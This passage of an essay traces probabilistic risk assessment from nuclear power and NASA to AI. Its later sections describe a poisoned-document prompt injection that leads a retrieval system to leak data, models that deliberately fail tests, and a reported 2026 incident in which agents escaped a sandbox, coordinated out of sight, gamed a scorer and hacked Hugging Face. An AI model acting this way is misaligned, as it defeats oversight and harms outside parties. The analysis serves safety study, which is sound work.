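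The fire damaged no fuel, and investigators could trace its course from the candle onward. The NRC had people who knew how to do risk assessment, because Rasmussen's team was still finishing its study. The team added a calculation about the fire to the final version, and the Commission had not yet disowned any part of their work. If a usable method, trained staff and a well-understood accident were enough, the NRC should have turned to PRA for fire protection in the late 1970s.

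The NRC wrote prescriptive rules instead. Before the fire, its staff had judged fire protection mainly by local fire codes and insurers' ratings, which aimed to save lives and property, not to keep a reactor core cool. The new requirements, known as Appendix R, took effect in November 1980. One option was to place redundant equipment at least 20 feet apart, with nothing combustible in between, and to install automatic fire detection and suppression. Plants also needed a trained fire team and a shutdown station independent of the main control room. Inspectors could check the spacing by measuring it, without knowing how often fires occurred. The NRC's main fire research program tested the assumptions behind these rules until 1983, when it began to support estimates of fire risk.

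The Reactor Safety Study had ranked common-cause failures among the major contributors to risk, but it had not identified fire as an important cause of them. So nobody could cite it after Browns Ferry to show that the NRC had ignored a warning about cables. Later work showed that this was a large omission. Many of the fire risk studies that Woods and colleagues reviewed estimated that fires alone caused core damage at least once in 10,000 years, or accounted for more than a fifth of the total core damage frequency, or both. Once in 10,000 years is twice the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts from all causes.

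Analysts also had no developed method for calculating fire risk. In 1977 the NRC hired researchers at the University of California at Los Angeles to create one. Their tools, including a computer model of how fires spread, were first used in the Zion and Indian Point studies of 1981 and 1982, when Appendix R was already in force.

The fire contributed to PRA, but slowly. Woods and colleagues count it among three events that accelerated the use of quantitative methods, along with the publication of the Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island. The fire probably had less effect than Three Mile Island partly because it was less serious, but severity cannot be the whole explanation. When Appendix R took effect, twenty months after Three Mile Island, the NRC was already ordering risk studies of other systems, yet it still chose to regulate fire protection through required distances and barriers.

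### NASA before and after Challenger

Bartel writes that the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) adopted fault trees in the 1960s but began to back away from them at about the time the nuclear industry took them up. This shift gave opponents of nuclear power an argument against the AEC's statistics.

NASA is usually said to have dropped numerical risk assessment because it disliked one result. Haggai Cohen, the agency's deputy chief engineer during the Apollo program, told the story in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). General Electric had calculated the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely as "less than 5 percent." NASA's administrator thought that publishing such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and disbanded the effort. Will Willoughby, who had been in charge of reliability and safety, agreed that this was when NASA "threw all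 that garbage out."

This account comes from what two officials recalled about twenty years later. NASA's guide to PRA opens the story with "Legend has it" and mentions only a calculation "of some sort." Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* repeats the account, but its quotations match the magazine's, so it is probably not an independent source. NASA certainly stopped estimating the risk of whole missions, but it is less certain that a single number was the reason. The motive is believable, since the AEC had concealed its 1965 damage estimates for much the same reason.

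NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis instead of probabilities. Engineers worked out how each part could fail and ranked it by the worst possible result. A part whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle was "Criticality 1." The ranking reflected how bad a failure could be but not how likely it was, so a part that might fail once in 50 flights could be on the same list as one that might fail once in a million.

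NASA could not avoid numerical risk estimates altogether. Because the Galileo probe to Jupiter carried plutonium, a presidential directive required a safety review of its planned launch from a space shuttle. The first study, by the J. H. Wiggins Company, appeared between 1979 and 1982. It found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract considered this record out of date and assumed a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each shuttle booster, with one in 10,000 as an alternative.

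In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems, working for the Air Force, called these assumptions arbitrary and put the failure rate at around one in 100. Two years later NASA's Johnson Space Center, in its own analysis, put the odds of a fracture in a booster's case or joints at one in 100,000. A similar failure destroyed Challenger in January 1986.

Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found the same disagreement inside NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, and managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He concluded that the managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy."

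Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22 percent at the engineers' rate and 0.025 percent at the managers'. A loss was therefore nearly 900 times as likely at the engineers' rate, which made the accident much stronger evidence against the managers' figure than Three Mile Island had been against the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. Even so, in March 1986 NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, presented a target as an estimate, telling a House committee that the true risk was one in 100,000 and adding, "that is our design objective."

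Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that ending risk analysis during Apollo was the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident, because designers then accepted dangers they had not measured. For example, the shuttle had no crew escape system, and a risk study might have made that harder to accept. But three years before the accident, NASA had an estimate of one in 100 for the risk of booster failure, and its managers preferred a lower one, so an earlier PRA would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it.

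After the Challenger accident, a committee of the National Research Council audited NASA's methods. It reported in January 1988 that they did not address the relative probabilities of different hazards and so did not measure risk, and it advised NASA to apply PRA to the shuttle. NASA had already begun a small risk management program. The Planning Research Corporation, which had worked for the AEC in the 1960s, finished a study for that program in December 1988. The study estimated the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and payload release at one in 78, within a factor of two. By the end of the shuttle program in 2011, NASA had lost one shuttle in that phase in 135 flights, which is within the estimated range.

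Even so, the revival was slow. Because NASA had decided early not to use probabilities, it had not recorded how long the shuttle's components had been in use, and analysts lacked the data they needed. George Rodney, NASA's head of safety, said in 1989 that for every strong supporter of PRA at the agency he could find ten people who thought it oversold. In *NASA Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, published in The Scientist, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed Challenger's launch, complained that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, his former employer and the maker of the boosters, had adequately rethought its approach to risk. NASA's procedural requirements for PRA (NASA 2004) took effect eighteen years after the Challenger accident and seventeen months after the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia.

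### Why it helps to have a method ready

Political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposed solutions and political circumstances develop largely independently, in three "streams." A proposal is most likely to succeed when the streams meet in a brief "policy window." Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a crisis or accident can open such a window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add a point that bears directly on PRA. Officials' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so specialists may need to prepare one in advance.

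The Reactor Safety Study took three years and cost about $3 million. If the NRC had started such a study in April 1979, it would have had results in 1982. But it could order risk studies of particular plants in 1980 because the techniques already existed and people knew how to use them. By 1982, the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was calling PRA important to licensing, new designs, and priorities for research and inspection.

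When the Browns Ferry fire occurred, by contrast, engineers already knew how to build barriers and separate cables, but a method for estimating fire risk was still years away. The NRC adopted these measures and tested many of the assumptions behind them afterward.

Someone also has to connect the solution to the problem. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). One of their techniques is to attach a worked-out solution to something policymakers already see as a problem (Hemesath, 2025, *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*). Levine fits the description well. As soon as the study was finished, he used it to look for regulations that were too strict or too weak, and he was running the NRC's research office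 when the accident happened. NASA had critics of its methods in 1986, but no comparable official who had spent a decade preparing an alternative.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events," sudden disasters that draw attention to a problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, but Three Mile Island, whose effects were less tangible, had less concrete results. This is still compatible with the revival of PRA if the opportunity for change that mattered was inside the NRC, which could use the method more widely without a vote in Congress.

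A solution that is ready before a disaster can still be a poor one. Birkland (2009) cautions that disasters create pressure to "do something" and asks whether officials learn the "correct" lessons from them. PRA first gave the NRC a good way to find weak equipment, and later a good way to model confused operators in a control room.

Cairney (2017) warns that most scholars apply Kingdon's ideas superficially, partly because the concepts are flexible enough to fit almost any case. One can describe nearly any reform that follows an accident as a solution passing through a policy window. The claim about timing is easier to test, because it would be wrong if regulators often postponed their response until a promising method was finished. Regulators did not postpone their response at Browns Ferry.

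### Which conditions were necessary

PRA came back at NASA after Challenger even though the agency's leaders had abandoned the whole approach, not only a misleading summary. An official rejection that leaves the method in place, like the NRC's in 1979, therefore helps a revival but is not essential to it. It probably saves time, because the NRC kept collecting data and training analysts while NASA did not. Wellock suggests that the 1979 decision also helped because analysts no longer had to use PRA to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could use it to make them safer.

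A severe accident can also revive the method. Challenger killed seven people and destroyed a $3 billion vehicle, but enough evidence survived for investigators to establish that hot gas had burned through the seals in a booster joint, and that earlier damage to such seals was related to cold weather. Without this evidence, nobody could have compared the accident with earlier estimates. Being able to reconstruct the accident therefore seems close to necessary for reviving the method.

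Somebody must still know how to use the method, though not necessarily inside the organization that needs it, because a method that has died out everywhere is much harder to revive. NASA could turn to contractors, and by 1986 it could learn from more than a decade of nuclear practice. Financial savings seem to affect how far a method spreads and how long it lasts. American utilities saved money with PRA and used it widely, while at NASA, where the data were expensive to collect and the benefits less immediate, many engineers remained doubtful.

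The two remaining conditions are that the method's findings matched the accident and that an inquiry had enough authority to make people notice the match. Both were met after Three Mile Island and Challenger. At Browns Ferry, an inquiry had no specific finding about fire to rediscover. This is the clearest difference between the fire and the other two accidents, and probably the best single explanation for their different results.

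The match took different forms, however. Analysts had produced a number before Challenger that turned out to be about right, while the study before Three Mile Island had identified important kinds of accident but given a total that later looked too low. A match is also easy to find or deny in hindsight. Supporters could have cited the study's warnings about common-cause failures to present Browns Ferry as a vindication, and critics could have dismissed Three Mile Island because the study did not include the exact sequence.

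Three cases cannot show much more than this. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and these accidents cover three of them. The cases are also not independent, since work prompted by Browns Ferry went into the risk studies that followed Three Mile Island, and NASA returned to a method that the nuclear industry had kept using. The choice of cases is probably biased too, since people write histories of PRA because it came back. If an accident once confirmed warnings produced with another neglected method, but nobody revived that method, people would have had little reason to record the connection.

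## Risk assessment of the nuclear kind applied to AI

NASA could return to PRA after Challenger because other industries had kept using the method. Researchers studying the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are now trying to use it too. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) single out the Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration because it showed that analysts could quantify a complex failure. Their history goes from the study to later refinements without mentioning the Lewis Committee, even though the committee raised several of the same problems in 1978.

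The paper grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modeling and governance. It concerns the most serious dangers, such as people using AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and AI systems escaping human control. It lists open questions, including what kind of diagram suits which risk, how many possible harms a model must cover, how to turn test results and expert opinion into probabilities, how to check the models' estimates, and who should build and audit the models. Developers of all three methods described below helped write the paper, so its judgments of those methods are not independent.

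### Listing hazards without components

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is the most direct adaptation of the nuclear method. It sets out a framework and provides a spreadsheet for applying it. A reactor analyst starts from pumps and valves with known functions, but an AI model has no such parts, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers therefore have no blueprint that explains the model's behavior.

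The framework divides the system into "aspects" instead. Some are capabilities, such as planning, and others are areas of knowledge, such as biochemistry. Affordances are the tools and access the system has, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems the system could harm.

Assessors take one aspect of an AI system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, as when a system plans an effective attack on a power grid, and from incompetence, as when it gives bad advice to a plant's operators. They can also examine combinations of aspects. For example, knowledge of cybersecurity is more dangerous in a system that also has privileged access to a network.

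For each hazard, assessors trace the steps that lead to harm, working either forward from the system, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. They use a list of mechanisms to consider how the harm might spread. In one mechanism, "correlation," many users make the same mistake because they rely on the same flawed system, which is a common-cause failure on the scale of a society.

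Because failure records are missing, assessors choose ranges instead of exact figures. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, and the highest covers probabilities of one in ten or more. The six severity levels run from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. The boundaries between these levels come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, not from accident data. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

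Wide probability bands avoid false precision, but they help only if assessors pick the right one. The paper offers everyday examples as a guide, and some are wrong. It puts the chance of rolling a double six three times in a row between one in 1,000 and one in 100, when it is one in 46,656. It also treats four of a kind in poker as rarer than a straight flush, when it is more common. No band covers probabilities between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. These errors are easy to correct, but they matter because assessors are supposed to calibrate their judgment against the examples.

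### A poisoned document

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers a question, and it can add outside documents to that knowledge base by itself. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later, a routine question leads the system to retrieve the document, follow the instructions and forward sensitive data to an outsider. The framework classes this breach of confidentiality as harm to individuals' privacy and security.

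The paper does not rate this pathway, but an assessor could do so using its rules. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of planting such a document over a year, a question then has a 50 percent chance of retrieving it, the system obeys the instructions 30 percent of the time, and a leak has a 5 percent chance of doing at least $10 million in damage. Multiplying these gives 0.0015, or about one in 670. At the lowest severity level, that is a risk level of 3.

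The 30 percent could come from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The 5 percent would probably be a guess. If that guess were off by a factor of ten, the risk level would change by one.

Rasmussen's team added up the risks of its accident sequences. The AI framework's report card shows only the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, so fifty pathways at level 5 get the same score as one. A separate table counts the scenarios in each band but gives no total. The framework is therefore better suited to finding and ranking weaknesses, which is the use the Lewis Committee preferred, than to estimating overall risk.

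Rankings can also depend on who does the analysis, as they did for the twin plants at Callaway and Wolf Creek. Under the framework, assessors record their assumptions, make independent estimates, discuss any large differences, and keep the highest estimate that still stands after discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. In a comparison of assessment methods, they rate PRA high on seven of nine criteria but low on enforcing objectivity.

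### Attack scenarios and expert estimates

Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, another research organization, developed a narrower, more numerical approach. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, analysts choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and method. They estimate the existing risk from historical data, then ask how much AI would add.

The second estimate usually starts with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A benchmark score measures what a model can do, but Touzet and colleagues insist that it is only an input to a risk estimate. Experts must judge, for example, how a model with a given score would change an attacker's chance of breaking into a network. Analysts turn these judgments into probability distributions and sample from them repeatedly to get a range for the expected annual damage.

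A companion study of cyberattacks considers four effects of AI: more attackers, more attempts by each, a better chance of success and more damage per attack. Suppose 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 attackers, three attempts, 8 percent and $1.2 million, the expected damage more than triples to about $35 million, even though none of the four figures rises by more than 60 percent.

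The calculation is only as good as its assumptions about how the figures are related. Most current risk models treat them as independent, partly because the number of possible relationships grows quickly, from ten pairs among five figures to 45 among ten. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study made the same complaint about its treatment of failures with a shared cause.

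The baseline will also become harder to establish. As attackers quietly adopt AI, historical data will no longer show what they could have done without it. Estimates of AI's added effect would then have to come from experiments with recruited participants.

Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have used language models' estimates instead. Studies have found these estimates coherent and sometimes close to those of human experts. Agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when the experts disagree with one another. The workshop paper also warns that using AI systems to judge the danger of similar systems is circular.

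### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

Krystal Jackson, the workshop paper's lead author, and other colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become too high. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. Each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Analysts can update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

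Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can plan a damaging cyberattack. They put the chance of such an attack in the next year at 5 percent if the model can plan one and 1 percent if it cannot, which gives 1.8 percent overall. The model then passes a test that capable models pass 90 percent of the time and other models 10 percent. The chance that it is capable rises to 69 percent, and the chance of an attack to about 3.8 percent. If a regulator had set a threshold of 3 percent, the new estimate could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

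If the model had failed the test, the estimate would have fallen to about 1.1 percent. Workshop participants worried that models may recognize when someone is testing them. A capable model that deliberately failed would make the estimate fall when it should have risen.

Larger networks also need many probabilities. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks cannot represent feedback, such as when defenders close one weakness and attackers move to another.

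### Failures that nobody can list

The main objection to all these methods is that PRA assumes analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues accept that this assumption fits language models poorly, because people use them for open-ended tasks and their errors can be hard to see. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

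The Lewis Committee accepted that nobody could list every way a reactor might fail either, but reactor analysts could work back from one well-defined outcome. A core melts only if it produces more heat than the coolant removes, whatever the cause. The outcomes in the AI framework range from theft to ecosystem collapse and share no such physical condition, so assessors have much less basis for judging how much their list leaves out.

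AI risks also involve opponents. Unlike a worn pump, an attacker looks for the moment when a failure would do the most damage, and a sufficiently capable AI system might too. If a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to get through. Adding two similar filters helps little if the same trick defeats all three. Perrow's objection that small failures combine in unforeseen ways applies here too.

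Proponents answer that developers already decide which dangers to test for, often without recording why, and that a systematic search should miss fewer dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good argument for listing the dangers systematically, but a weaker one for trusting the probabilities assigned to them.

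Workshop participants replied more cautiously, suggesting that many current models in effect give a lower bound on risk because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still show which safeguard would help most, and several models built on different assumptions might agree on the safeguard even if their totals differ widely. But a regulator needs an upper bound to judge whether a system is safe enough, so a lower bound does not justify the thresholds that Bayesian networks are meant to enforce.

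Touzet and colleagues propose combining probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. They found this combination in all five fields they surveyed: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. In nuclear power, defense in depth limited the harm a bad risk estimate could do. But Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet give strong guarantees about systems as opaque as current AI models. Until someone can, AI regulators would have to rely more heavily on uncertain estimates than the NRC ever did.

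### The evidence in 1975 and now

AI analysts have no equivalent of the failure rates that Rasmussen's team could borrow from other industries. Their one advantage is that they can run the system itself thousands of times. However, laboratory tests show how an AI model behaves in the laboratory, while the risk depends on who uses it, what it is used against and how well those targets are defended.

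Expert judgment has to fill the gap, as it did in 1975. The Lewis Committee defended such judgment, but not for events that nobody had experienced, which would include an AI catastrophe.

Reactors had only a short operating history by 1975, but it included thousands of reports of lesser failures, which the NRC's precursor program later used. Records of AI incidents are much less useful. They often omit which tools an attacker used, databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, and developers have reasons to report successes more readily than failures. Workshop participants wanted an independent body to collect reports, modeled on NASA's system for aviation.

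Reactors also changed fairly slowly, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within weeks. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore require assessors to record which version they examined and recommend a new assessment after a major update. The workshop's participants favored similar triggers for reassessment but doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

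Analysts can check some of the steps in a risk model by experiment. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups complete a task such as a hacking challenge. The study could test a prediction that access would double the success rate, but it could not measure how many people would attempt a real attack or how much damage they would do.

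### What regulators require and what developers use

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties, including by modeling and estimating "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to society. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues report that experts disagree about what the state of the art is, so it is unclear which of the methods above would satisfy the Code.

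American state laws also leave the method open. According to the workshop paper, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law specifies how much harm matters but not how likely it must be, whereas the NRC's 1986 safety goals specified a probability.

According to Jackson and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks still relied largely on qualitative thresholds or on what a model could do as of September 2026. A typical threshold is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This approach resembles the AEC's design basis accidents more than PRA, because experts use their judgment to decide which dangers count.

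Neither the workshop paper nor Touzet and colleagues identify a developer or regulator that decides whether to release a model by calculating the probability of harm. Some companies may make such estimates privately. The published tools are at an early stage. PRA for AI, the website for Wisakanto's framework, lists only alpha versions of the spreadsheet. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should build the risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. No regulator has yet set such a limit as a probability. The workshop's participants could not agree on how to validate the estimates.

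## Whether an AI accident would revive a neglected safety method

In July 2026, when AI developers still relied mainly on judgment rather than calculated risk, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, and nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some security experts had thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act.

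### Why an accident might help

People can easily dismiss warnings about something that has never happened. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that many had treated misalignment, in which an AI system chooses actions its user did not intend, as science fiction. One real case shows that such behavior is possible and gives officials something definite to prevent, though it cannot show how common the behavior is.

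Officials' attention soon moves on after an accident, so researchers have a reason to prepare methods before anyone in power wants them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other hazardous industries already wrote safety cases, so an AI company that wanted one after an accident would have examples to follow.

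A single accident may not change policy by itself, and PRA gained from more than one event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the Hugging Face attack alone would bring regulation, but the attack came only months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials with its ability to find weaknesses in software.

None of this is a reason to wait for an accident. According to an article in Just Security, public support for nuclear power fell sharply after Three Mile Island, and the United States could fall behind in AI if AI had a similar disaster. On this view, preparing a safety method early protects the industry as well as the public.

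### Why AI might not follow the nuclear path

The NRC could order risk studies in 1980 because it licensed the plants. No American agency licenses the most advanced AI models. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but it expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Wallich noted that most existing rules do not cover systems a company uses only internally, and the July attack came from internal testing. California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

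AI companies also face stronger competition than utilities did in 1979. Most American utilities then sold electricity in their own territories, so they could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a neighbor. An AI company that stops training might lose customers to a competitor. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that, in September 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

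AI systems also change faster than an inquiry can work. One of the models in the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had become widely available on July 9. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. A finding about one model's behavior may not hold for the next. Nuclear reactors were replaced much less often, and many of those running in 1980 were still running decades later.

The NRC had decades to apply the lessons of Three Mile Island, but an AI accident might be too severe to learn from, for example if a system permanently escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic. Investigators might also fail to find the cause of a smaller accident, particularly if the AI system had altered the records of what it did.

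Even an accident of the right size can lead to a poor response. In June 2026, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The controls ended two weeks later, after the company had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for the severity of such workarounds. The scale may be useful, but the restriction was blunt. A company could also respond too narrowly, by repairing one weakness and changing nothing else. The NRC would have made that mistake if it had responded to the Browns Ferry fire, which a candle started, only by banning candles.

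### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI's employees were unaware of the break-in for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

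OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had nevertheless communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

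Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their test, as early reports had said. Many of those that looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it to help other agents.

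The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they noted. They did not examine earlier incidents, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. The inquiry was narrow, but the report appeared about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, early enough to influence the response.

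### Model behavior or poor configuration

The cause of the attack affects which remedy receives money and attention. If models pursue goals their developers did not intend, companies need better supervision and better alignment, which means training models to act as intended. If a competent security team would have contained the same models, companies mainly need ordinary computer security.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, emphasized the models' behavior and called the attack clear evidence that society does not know how to make such agents fully safe. The office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, also described the attack as a case of misalignment.

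Jake Williams, a researcher at IANS Research, suspected a "control failure" in OpenAI's testing laboratory. An article in Lawfare questioned how the company had told the story, since describing models as too capable to contain also advertises them, while a badly configured test would only embarrass the company. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for relying on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He thought the company should have repeated the assessment whenever the model gained new abilities during the task.

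The independent findings support both explanations. OpenAI gave some agents impossible tasks and failed to keep the agents apart, and both are faults in the test. But better-behaved agents would have reported that their tasks were impossible. Instead, as the attack grew, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined it.

Incidents at other companies make it harder to blame OpenAI alone. Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after July and found three incidents. Several companies can make similar mistakes in setting up tests, so this does not settle the question. A later event at OpenAI is more informative. OpenAI had spent weeks tightening security, but on September 20 a model in training still exploited a flaw in the network restrictions and gained limited internet access.

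Three Mile Island had more than one cause, and probabilistic risk assessment could gain support from it because the method covered both faulty equipment and human error. A safety case has a similar advantage because it must include arguments that a model is unlikely to misbehave and that containment would hold if it did. Alignment research would benefit much less if everyone decided that an AI accident was a security lapse.

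### Pauses, monitoring and outside evaluators

OpenAI's policies already included much of what it did next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading companies had set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development as well as before release for systems at its "Critical" level, which could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm. Days after the July announcement, experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved might have reached the level at which OpenAI's policies called for a temporary pause.

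OpenAI paused some work in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving particular results, to train the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident.

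Within weeks of the July break-in, OpenAI put into practice a pause that had existed mainly as a written commitment, but the growing abilities of its models were also pushing it to do so. On August 7 it determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's statement that the August measures were not solely a response to the attack. The 11-day halt followed a new incident.

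In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That summer it paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks anyway, according to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November it said it had also delayed a stage of pretraining, in which a model first learns patterns from large amounts of data, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. Without the pledge, Anthropic could decide for itself when each pause had lasted long enough.

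OpenAI also used monitoring before the attack, and has since extended it to cover more of the models' tool use. According to Help Net Security, staff should pause the affected activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company later replayed the records of the July attack through the expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened in July. The September incident was a better test, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

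Outside evaluation had been closer to a neglected proposal. METR found that the early policies included an intention to explore third-party oversight. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. The July investigation had given both companies an example of how this might work. Its terms also showed a weakness, because outsiders cannot tell the public anything that the company is free to remove from their report.

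Some of the engineering appears to be new. OpenAI built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own. It is useful in an emergency, but someone still has to notice that a model is misbehaving.

### Safety cases move into practice

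OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, said the company was introducing a safety-case process that asked for stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. The document also grouped its safeguards under defense in depth, an old principle of the nuclear industry.

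The September guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the details. Developers should stop rewarding models that exploit flaws in a training task, use models from the current training run to attack their own containment, and keep records that nobody can alter. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

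Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers responsible for the run would be held accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. These incentives might work, but the company would still be judging its own safety case, a conflict of interest like the AEC's.

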